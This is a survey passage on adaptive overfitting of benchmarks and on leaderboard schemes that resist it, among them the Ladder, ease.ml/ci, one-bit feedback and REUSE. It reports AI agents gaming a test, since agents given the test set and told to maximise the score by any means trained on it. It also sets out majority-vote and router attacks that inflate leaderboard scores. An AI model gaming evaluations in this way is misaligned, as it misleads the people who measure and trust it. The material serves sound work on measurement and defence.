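Each new record is at least η lower than the last, so there can be at most about 1/η records. The times and values of the records determine the whole history, and Blum and Hardt show that k submissions can produce at most (4k/η)^(1/η+2) histories. With high probability, the published record then always stays within τ of the lowest true error rate among the submissions so far.

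The tolerance τ has to cover both the step and the sampling error. A smaller step makes the record more precise but allows more possible histories. The best balance requires a test set of order ln k/τ³. Blum and Hardt prove that every method needs a test set of at least order ln k/τ², even for classifiers fixed in advance, and they leave open the gap between this bound and ln k/τ³.

At τ = 0.1 and β = 0.05, their count gives about 43,000 examples for a thousand submissions and 67,000 for a million. Gaussian noise needs about 270,000 and 10 million. (The count is generous. Since records can only fall, a tighter version, which is not in the paper, requires only about 15,000 examples for a thousand submissions.)

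The √k lower bound doesn't apply to the Ladder because the Ladder doesn't estimate every submission's error. If a classifier doesn't set a record, its developer learns only that. This may be enough for a competition, but not for an organiser who has to report how good each model is.

A full leaderboard needs more than one record, so Blum and Hardt suggest running one Ladder per team, if nobody holds several accounts, or one per rank. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data required grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. This follows from the counting argument, because each account has its own history, so the numbers of histories multiply and their logarithms add. Teams that react to one another's public scores have the same effect as one participant with many accounts. Allouah and Duchi show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with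 Richer Feedback?* (2026) that the protection also weakens when a leaderboard ranks models by several criteria.

For practical use, Blum and Hardt offer a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It publishes a new record if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two classifiers' losses. They call this a heuristic because it assumes that the classifiers are independent of the test set and doesn't account for how often the server applies it.

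They tried this version against the majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels, and made the attack stronger by combining only the submissions that had set a record. The final score was no better than the expected best score among the random submissions. Each record makes the next one harder to reach by chance, so k random submissions produce only about ln k records, which leaves the attacker few submissions to combine. *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) reports a simulation in which an attacker with 8,000 queries and a panel of 200 examples succeeded in all 20 runs when the server released plain scores, and in none when it used the Ladder.

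Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder's ranking was nearly the same as Kaggle's. Only a few of the top ten traded places, and most of the top ten were statistically indistinguishable from the winner. The competition had little overfitting, so the replay shows only that the Ladder would have done no harm.

### A set number of pass-or-fail releases

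Many software teams use continuous integration, in which a server runs tests after every code change and reports whether the change passed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) adapts this to models. The team specifies a condition, for instance that a new model must be at least two percentage points more accurate than the old one. It also sets a tolerance, a failure probability and the number H of models that one test set should support. The system calculates how many labelled examples this requires. After H models, it prompts the team for a new test set, and the developers can have the old one.

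If developers see every result, there are at most 2^H histories. A condition on one model's accuracy therefore requires

(H·ln 2 + ln(1/β))/(2τ²)

labels. For 32 models and β = 0.0001, that is 6,279 at a tolerance of five percentage points. A fresh test set for every model would take about 81,000 labels, while one shared test set whose results stay hidden from the developers would take 2,536.

Both the counting method and fresh test sets need labels roughly in proportion to H, but the counting method needs extra labels for the small failure probability only once. At a tolerance of five points, each further model requires 139 more labels with the counting method, compared with more than 2,500 with fresh test sets.

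Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 models practical, because two to four engineers can produce them in a day. At a tolerance of one point, the formula requires 156,955 labels. A condition on the difference between two models requires about 642,000.

Successive versions of a model usually agree on most examples, however, and this makes the difference easier to estimate. If they disagree on at most 10% of examples, Bennett's inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, lowers the 642,000 to about 67,000. Nobody has to label the examples on which both versions agree, since these can't affect the difference. A single comparison to within one point then takes 2,188 labels. (Applying the count for 32 models to this figure as well would raise it to about 6,800 per model.)

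Renggli and colleagues also offer a hybrid mode, in which the server reports each failure but retires the test set when a model first passes. Until then, developers can see only an unbroken run of failures, as in a round of Everlasting Validation, so testing 32 models requires no more labels than if the developers saw no results. This mode works best for conditions that models rarely meet, such as a jump of ten points. If models pass often, the team must keep labeling new test sets.

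Renggli and colleagues tested the system by replaying eight successive models from a competition on recognising emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality alone would have required more than 44,000 labels for a tolerance of two points. With the savings from similar predictions, the competition's 5,509 test examples were enough for a tolerance of two points without feedback and 2.2 points with it. The original developers had received no feedback, so the replay tested the label counts but not the protection against adaptive developers.

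Each new test set adds its own chance of error, and ease.ml/ci doesn't reduce the error allowance for later sets. At β = 0.0001 per test set and one new set a month, this hardly matters, because the union bound on the total chance of error reaches 5% only after 500 months.

### One bit per model for research agents

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested how well AI agents do with such limited feedback. The agents, instances of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and submitted it. The eight tasks included classifying images, predicting income from census data, modelling text and predicting which of two answers people prefer.

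The server returned a single bit, which told the agent whether the model had improved on the best so far. Unlike the Ladder, it had no minimum step. To limit the number of histories, Bertran and colleagues instead fixed the maximum number of submissions, T, and of improvements in advance. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the j-th improvement can come about in at most C(T−1, j−1) ways, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. With a share β_j of the failure probability, the measured score of that model is accurate to within

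√(ln(2·C(T−1, j−1)/β_j)/(2n)).

With 50 submissions, seven improvements, n = 5,000 and an overall β of 0.05, the margin is 2.4 percentage points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh, which has about 14 million possible histories. A sharper inequality for yes-or-no outcomes gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, whose test sets had 5,000 to 50,000 examples. The measured scores differed from those on separate holdout data by at most 1.9 points.

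On all eight tasks, the agents did at least as well with one bit of feedback as with full scores. If this holds more generally, an organiser loses little by withholding scores from such agents. The evidence is limited to three runs per task with agents built on one language model, and human developers may make better use of small differences in score.

Bertran and colleagues also studied how much information it takes to describe what an agent has found. One instance of the model condensed the agent's strategy into at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A fresh instance then trained a model from this description and the training data, without access to the original code or the test set. In 38 of 41 cases, it came within 5% of the original score. With an empty description, it matched only the agent's first attempt.

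The counting argument also works with possible descriptions in place of histories, but there are far too many descriptions for a useful bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test examples, the bound for a 32-token description allows an error of about 20 percentage points. The bound also covers only the reproduced model, not the original. The method is therefore more useful as a practical check for overfitting.

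To test it as a check for overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave agents direct access to the test examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on holdout data. In all 38 of these cases, a 128-token description failed to reproduce the score, as it did in six of the other 64, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%. But the agents overfitted blatantly, by training on the test examples themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether the check would catch a developer who overfits gradually by reading scores.

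These guarantees all also assume that the developer learns about the test set only through the decisions. A language model may have seen public test examples during training. Bertran and colleagues found no sign of this but do not consider the concern fully resolved.

### An allowance that never runs out

The one-bit scheme and ease.ml/ci stop after a set number of submissions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, present REUSE, which can keep using the same test set for ever. They developed it for AI agents that modify their own prompts, code or models and keep whatever scores better on a benchmark. In each round, the agent proposes up to K candidates. The server compares each with the current system, promotes one or none, and tells the agent only that decision. With probability at least 1 − α, every promoted candidate is truly better than the system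 it replaces. (α has the same role here as in the quality-preserving database.)

The server compares the candidate with the current system using a paired sign test. It ignores tasks on which both systems succeed or both fail, because these don't show which system is better. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it wins each remaining task with probability at most one half. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin, tossed once for each remaining task, lands heads at least as many times as the candidate won. The comparison has a total error allowance of δ. Half goes to the sign test, which the candidate passes if the p-value is at most δ/2, and half goes to a lower bound on the size of the improvement. If several candidates pass, the server promotes the one with the largest measured gain.

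In round t, after p promotions, the allowance is

δ = α·w_t·v_p / (C(t−1, p)·K^(p+1)),

with w_t = 1/(t(t+1)) and v_p = 1/((p+1)(p+2)).

The denominator counts the comparisons that could have occurred. There are C(t−1, p) ways to choose the rounds in which the promotions happened, K^p ways to choose the promoted candidates, and K candidates in the current round. Together, these comparisons use α·w_t·v_p of the error allowance. The weights w_t (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, and so do the weights v_p, so the total over all rounds and histories is at most α, and nobody has to decide in advance when to stop.

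### The experiment on forest data

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a dataset for predicting the type of forest cover from map data. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that trains a classifier. The researchers did 30 runs of 200 rounds for each of two test set sizes. They counted a promotion as false if the new classifier was no better than the old one on 50,000 separate examples. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy.

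| Rule for promotion | n = 2,000: promotions per run | n = 2,000: false, all runs | n = 2,000: final gain | n = 10,000: promotions per run | n = 10,000: false, all runs | n = 10,000: final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it scores higher | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 14.2 | 71 | 7.19 |
| Every test at the 5% level | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 8.1 | 3 | 7.23 |
| 5% divided among all 1,600 tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 6.5 | 0 | 6.90 |
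| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 5.9 | 0 | 7.19 |

At n = 2,000, about a fifth of the promotions under the simplest rule were false, yet the final gain was as large as under REUSE. Most of the false steps were small, and later changes made up for them. The benefit of REUSE is that the organiser can trust each promotion, which matters if every promoted version goes to users.

The third rule also made no false promotions, although it corrects only for the number of tests, not for the effect of earlier answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that counting histories was necessary against this agent.

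The formula for δ also doesn't explain why REUSE made so much more progress than the third rule at n = 2,000. In the main runs, REUSE first screened changes on 20,000 development examples and queried the test set only when a draft looked clearly better. In a later series of runs with the same settings, it queried the test set about four times per run. With one candidate at a time, the allowance for a fourth query after three promotions is still 0.05/400, or one in 8,000.

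A variant that consulted the test set in every round also made no false promotions. But across 30 runs it made only 30 true promotions at n = 2,000 and 100 at n = 10,000, compared with 38 and 194 for the third rule. Organisers with limited test data seem to gain more from consulting the test set rarely than from any refinement of the statistics.

Sun and colleagues also use the test set to calculate how much total progress they can certify. Comparing the final system directly with the first, they certified an average gain of 3.1 points at n = 2,000 and 5.3 at n = 10,000, when the actual gains were about seven points. The certified gain was below the measured gain in all 60 runs.

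### The price of not growing

REUSE stays valid for ever because δ keeps shrinking, but a smaller δ makes real improvements harder to detect. If the candidate and the current system have different outcomes on a fraction d of tasks, the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect is about

√(2d·ln(2/δ)/n).

The table applies this formula to a test set of 10,000 tasks, with α = 0.05, eight candidates per round and d = 10%. The last column shows how many tasks would be needed to keep the detectable gain at its initial level of 1.2 percentage points.

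| Round | Earlier promotions | Smallest detectable gain, n = 10,000 | Tasks needed to detect 1.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 points | 10,000 |
| 200 | 0 | 1.8 points | 24,000 |
| 200 | 5 | 3.2 points | 73,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 5.0 points | 177,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 4.0 points | 111,000 |

The formula is slightly pessimistic, but exact binomial probabilities give similar results. If the two systems differ on exactly 1,000 tasks, a candidate needs to win 551 of them to pass in round 1, and 656 to pass in round 200 after five promotions. A change that improves the system by two points would probably pass in round 1 but almost certainly fail in round 200.

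Promotions raise the smallest detectable gain much more than rounds do. Without promotions, 200 rounds raise it only from 1.2 to 1.8 points, because w_t shrinks only polynomially. Each promotion multiplies the number of possible histories by a large factor. An agent that submits many small improvements one at a time therefore raises this threshold much faster than one that submits them together.

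An organiser who can buy some data could combine the two approaches. Keeping the detectable gain at 1.2 points through round 200 and five promotions takes a test set about seven times the original size, or slightly less than two triplings. This extension is not in the paper, but the counting argument still applies without a new proof, as long as the timing of the purchases depends only on the decisions. Each history of decisions then determines both the candidates and the size of the test set, so every comparison on the list is still an ordinary test on independent examples. The organiser can also keep all the old examples, which was much harder to justify for servers that release noisy scores.

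Sun and colleagues prove that other rules of a similar kind can't avoid the rising threshold. Their proof describes an agent that overfits even though it sees only promotion decisions. The agent uses the majority-vote attack, with promotions in place of scores. It submits candidates that each combine a small real improvement with a random change that has no effect on average. It chooses the size of the real improvement so that a candidate is promoted only if its random change happens to fit the test set. Each promotion therefore identifies a lucky change. After P promotions, the agent submits a candidate that adds another copy of all the lucky changes and no further improvement.

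The threshold for ln(1/δ) has to grow at least like P·ln(Kt/P) to withstand the attack. REUSE's threshold grows the same way, to first order. The theorem covers rules that compare a standardised average with a fixed threshold, and its construction uses scores between 0 and 1 instead of pass or fail. It leaves open whether a rule of a completely different form could detect small gains for longer.

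## How much real benchmarks overfit, and how they are renewed

Earlier sections showed how a determined developer can exploit a test set, but most developers don't try to. Researchers have used some public test sets for a decade or more. If scores on those sets are still roughly right, an organiser may not need budgets, fees or growing samples. One way to check is to collect new test examples by the original method and compare the published models' scores on both sets.

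### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had been tuning image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs, for about ten years, so there was good reason to expect overfitting. On a two-class test set of 10,000 examples, the same size as CIFAR-10's, the majority-vote attack can produce a false gain of ten percentage points with only about a thousand submissions.

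In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) built a new CIFAR-10 test set and found that a broad range of models lost 4% to 10% in accuracy. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they added ImageNet and more models. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

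Such a drop can have three causes. Write A for a model's accuracy on a test set and P for its accuracy on the population behind that set. Then

A_old − A_new = (A_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − A_new).

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is sampling error in the new test set. With 10,000 new images, sampling error is at most about one point at 95% confidence, so it can't explain the ImageNet result. Nobody can separate the other two for a single model, but they produce different patterns across many models. Newer models result from more tuning on the old test set, so they should have lost the most if overfitting caused the drop.

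The models ranked nearly the same on the new test sets as on the old ones, and the most accurate models lost the least accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method based on random features fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet.

The slopes above one could arise even if newer models cope no better with a change of images. Recht and colleagues sketch a model in which every image has a difficulty, every classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If all the new images are harder by the same amount, Φ⁻¹(accuracy) falls equally for every classifier, but classifiers close to 100% accuracy lose fewer percentage points. The published accuracies fit this pattern closely. Φ⁻¹(accuracy) fell by about the same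 amount for old and new models, by 0.42 to 0.47 for the seven CIFAR-10 models in the paper's main comparison and by 0.31 to 0.36 for the eight ImageNet models. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

So a decade of tuning did not make newer models overfit more than older ones. Recht and colleagues point out that the tuning could still have inflated all scores by the same amount. Ruling that out would have required splitting the original collection at random and keeping one part hidden for years, and they know of no such hidden part for either dataset.

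### Over a hundred Kaggle competitions

Kaggle splits each competition's test set into a public part, which supplies the live ranking, and a private part, which it holds in reserve and uses once to determine the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019) compared the two rankings in over a hundred competitions held over several years and found little evidence of substantial overfitting across different kinds of data, loss measures and participants.

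This result complements the one from the new photographs, since two parts of one test set are less likely to differ in difficulty than two separately collected sets. Individual competitions can still show large gaps between public and private scores. *Kaggle Chronicles* plots the competitions with the largest average gaps, but either overfitting or a difference between the two parts could cause them.

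Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why overfitting has been so mild. Researchers may mostly react to clear improvements on the best result so far, behaving as if the Ladder were in place. Or the models people train may be too similar for anyone to exploit chance patterns in the test set. Recht and colleagues found that convolutional networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but they found little evidence for either explanation over the other.

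### Tuning directly on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) measured how much a developer gains by using the test set to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that are chosen before training. The experiment used two image or signal benchmarks (CIFAR-10 and the small synthetic MNIST-1D) and three language tasks, with eight model architectures on each.

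Every run started with a new random split into training, validation and test data. The researchers trained a model with each of 30 random configurations, then picked the configuration that did best on the validation data and the one that did best on the test data. The gain from cheating is the difference in test accuracy between these two configurations. With 30 runs per architecture, they trained 36,000 models in total. The table shows three of the five benchmarks.

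| Benchmark | Average gain, by architecture | Runs with no gain | Effect on the ranking if everyone tunes on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 points | 48% | None |
| MRPC (recognising paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% | Two neighbouring models swap places |

In most of the runs without a gain, the same configuration was best on both sets, so both led to the same pick and no gain was possible. On the image benchmarks, the average gain was about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs. The gain still came from overfitting, because the two picks did equally well on the new CIFAR-10 images from 2019, within the variation between runs.

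Fregonara and colleagues conclude that tuning on the test set does little harm to a ranking if every developer does it, but it does matter if only some do. On MRPC, the second-best architecture scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, while the best scored 86.2% when tuned on validation data, so a team that cheated with the second-best architecture would have appeared to win.

The theory also predicts small gains for this design. Random configurations don't depend on earlier scores, so they are non-adaptive queries, and only the final choice depends on the test data. In an additional experiment with 100 configurations and 10,000 test examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound guarantee, with 95% probability, that all 100 scores are within about two points of their true values. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overfitting when developers use each score to design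 the next model. Fregonara and colleagues list this among their limitations, along with the overfitting that may build up when many groups share a test set for years.

### Several criteria create more ways to be best

Most of this reassuring evidence concerns benchmarks with a single score. Many language-model benchmarks report results for several tasks, which users weight according to their needs. Allouah and Duchi ask how much test data an organiser needs if the server must report the best score so far under any weighting a user requests.

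How fast the required test set grows with the number of submissions, k, depends on the number of criteria, d. For any fixed d and a fixed tolerance, it grows only like log k. But once d reaches a constant multiple of log k, it grows like √k, as it does for a server that answers arbitrary adaptive queries. Between these two cases, the amount of test data that adaptivity requires grows exponentially with d.

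The reason is a quantity that Allouah and Duchi call *frontier capacity*. It is the length of the longest possible sequence of models in which each new model beats all the earlier ones, by at least a set margin, under some permitted weighting. Their example has three models and two criteria, with lower scores being better:

| Model | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Equal weights | Criterion 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
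| First | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second model sets a record under equal weights, by a margin of 0.1. The third model is no better than the first under those weights, so readers would learn nothing new about it from a leaderboard with a single ranking. But for a user who cares only about the second criterion, the third model beats the previous best by 0.3.

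The Ladder is protected because a single ranking with a margin of γ allows at most about 1/γ new records. With d criteria and free choice of weights, the possible number of records can grow exponentially with d. An attacker can plan a long sequence of models in advance, each the best under its own weighting, and give each a small extra loss that encodes an adaptive query. Each model remains the best under its weighting whatever the answer to the query is, so the server has to report its score, which reveals the answer. The leaderboard then answers one adaptive query per model, and the √k lower bound applies.

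Publishing only the winner's name doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can submit pairs of models, one encoding the unknown answer and the other a known threshold, and find the answer by binary search. Restricting the weightings helps much more. If the organiser ranks models on each criterion separately and allows no combinations, there can be only about d/γ records, and the √k dependence requires on the order of k criteria instead of log k.

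### An attack on four language-model benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi also tested an attack on archived results from real benchmarks. They chose two language models with complementary strengths and built thousands of routers, each of which used a random rule to send every question to one model or the other. After submitting these routers, they combined the most promising rules by majority vote into a final router, which was the only adaptive submission.

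The attacker saw only some of the scores. Under *scalar feedback*, the server published an overall score only when it was a new record. Under *Pareto feedback*, it published a router's scores on all tasks unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The score gap in the table is the largest difference during a trial between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

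| Benchmark | Score gap, Pareto (90th percentile) | Score gap, scalar (90th percentile) | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.36 points | 4.14 points | 95% | 49% |

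In 250 trials per benchmark, no final router ranked first on the held-out questions. The server published even the tiniest improvement, so the figures for scalar feedback don't show that the Ladder fails. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than half a point on HELM Capabilities, the rate of false winners dropped to 8% with scalar feedback, but only to 67% with Pareto feedback. Larger margins protect more but also hide real improvements.

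The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others, nearly all of them random. Allouah and Duchi say their results do not show how often ordinary development runs into this weakness. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guide later models and then checking the resulting gains on fresh data. For now, the results from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Kaggle are good evidence about ordinary use of a single score but much weaker evidence about benchmarks that publish a profile of scores.

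### The ARC Prize's hidden tasks

Organisers who do worry about reuse have to decide when and how to replace their questions. The ARC Prize, mentioned earlier for its roughly 10,000 scores on 100 private tasks, is a well-documented case. The first two versions of its benchmark, ARC-AGI, consist of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to work out the rule.

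Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that the hidden ARC tasks had not changed since 2019 and that four competitions had used them for live leaderboards. Each score could reveal a little about the tasks, so the organisers planned two larger sets, one for live scores and one for final scores.

They already had a rough check for overfitting on a second leaderboard, where they compared scores on 100 "semi-private" tasks and 400 public ones. They considered a result overfit if the two scores differed by more than ten points, as they did for one system that scored 62.8% on the public tasks and 47.5% on the semi-private ones. With so few tasks, sampling error alone would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time for a system that solves half of all tasks.

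*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, ARC-AGI-2, which appeared in March 2025 with 120 semi-private tasks for live scores and 120 private ones for final scores. That year's 15,154 entries could therefore overfit the first set without affecting the second. This is a form of data splitting, with one fresh sample for all the final scores. The sets are still small, so the winning score of 24% has a standard error of about four points, and the final ranking can't separate fourth place (6.67%) from fifth (6.53%).

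The new tasks were also far harder. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model solved 53% of the semi-private tasks in the first version and 3% in the second. The winning system from 2024 fell from 56% to 2.5%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, February 2026) reports a solver that reached 72.9% on the semi-private tasks and 76.1% on the public ones. The 3.2-point gap is smaller than the standard error for 120 tasks, and Land attributes part of it to technical problems during the official run.

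Meanwhile the organisers had become concerned about a problem that hidden tasks don't solve. Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's numbering of colours in its reasoning although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material. A developer can also generate huge numbers of similar puzzles and train on them. The resulting model performs better on the population of ARC puzzles, so its score on a hidden sample is accurate and none of the schemes in earlier sections would reject it. But the score no longer measures how well the model handles unfamiliar problems.

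*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark, which consists of small interactive games without instructions, with 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The hidden games deliberately differ from the public ones. They are harder and share few mechanics with them. The official leaderboard never reports scores on the public games, because a program can reach 100% on them by replaying human moves.

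In an early test, the foundation hired researchers to write supporting software for a few public games, then tried it on others. With one such program, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. By July 2026, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reported that agents scored near the maximum on the public games and that their performance on the hidden ones was unknown.

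### Renewal by date

Other benchmarks, such as LiveBench, one of the four that Allouah and Duchi attacked, regularly replace their questions to limit contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. Questions about recent events give stronger protection, because a model can't have read about an event that happened after its training data ended.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) uses event dates to test whether language models accept false passages as true. Its 3,629 questions fall into an older group, about events up to April 2024, and a newer group, about events from November 2024 to April 2026. As models are trained on more recent data, the newer group gradually becomes an older one, and the organisers can add a new one.

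Renewal by date and renewal triggered by a spent budget protect against different things. Renewal by date doesn't depend on how much the questions have been used. If an organiser replaces 1,000 questions every month and publishes plain scores, an attacker can exceed a tolerance of 0.1 with about 100 submissions, long before the month is over. In a month with few submissions, the organiser throws away questions that were still good.

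Everlasting Validation and EverlastingTO buy new data as they are used, but they can't detect contamination. If a model was trained on the questions in both S and T, both averages rise together, so the check passes and the server reports an inflated score.

An organiser could combine the two and renew the test set at a fixed date or when the budget runs out, whichever comes first. The accuracy proof for Everlasting Validation allows this, because ending a round early only reduces the number of answers the union bound has to cover. The pricing is less suited to this, because a round that ends early may not have collected enough fees to buy the next test set.

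### When new questions come from a different population

All the schemes that buy data assume that every example comes from the same population, which is hard to ensure. In the 2019 replication of ImageNet, Recht and colleagues used the same source, period and instructions as the original creators, and accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. An organiser who had promised a tolerance of ten points and bought new data this carefully would have broken the promise at the first renewal, even if nobody had overfitted.

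The difference probably came from the human labellers. Recht and colleagues assembled three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidate photographs, all with correct labels. The sets differed in how often workers, shown an image, had agreed that it belonged to its class:

| Average share of workers who selected the image | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
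| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

Differences like these can also disrupt a single round. Suppose the organiser of an Everlasting Validation server buys S under the first of these rules and T under the second. A typical classifier's averages on S and T would then differ by more than eight points. At a tolerance of 0.1, the check allows a difference of five points, so the first query would probably end the round, and its sender could owe the high price without having adapted to anything. The organiser can prevent this by buying one batch and splitting it randomly into S and T.

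The same method works between rounds if the organiser buys the data for several rounds at the start and shuffles them. But this loses one of the scheme's main advantages, that users pay for later purchases. At a tolerance of 0.1 and β = 0.05, the first three rounds together need about 240,000 examples, compared with 18,270 for the first round alone. Questions about current events can't be bought in advance, because the events haven't happened yet.

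Sometimes the questions stay the same and only the judgements of the right answers change. For *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new annotators judge which documents were relevant to the queries in a widely used 2019 test of search engines. The annotators often disagreed with the original judgements. The overall ranking of systems stayed similar, but some systems dropped considerably. Parry and colleagues see this as evidence that a test collection can expire, because developers may have fitted their systems to one group's idea of relevance.

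If the population has to change, the organiser can at least measure the change by running a set of reference models on both the old and the new questions. Lowering Φ⁻¹(accuracy) by 0.45 for every model would have predicted the new accuracy of all seven CIFAR-10 models in the main comparison to within half a point. Subtracting a constant number of points isn't enough, since the CIFAR-10 models lost anywhere from 3 to 15 points.

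That regularity was observed in image classifiers, and it can fail elsewhere. In FutureBench, telling the language model DeepSeek-V3 to check a passage but give it priority made the model accept false answers 6.9 points more often on older events and 4.4 points less often on newer ones. No single correction could make the two groups of events comparable for every model and prompt. Lai and Huang therefore recommend rerunning the old questions for comparisons over time and reporting results on new ones separately.
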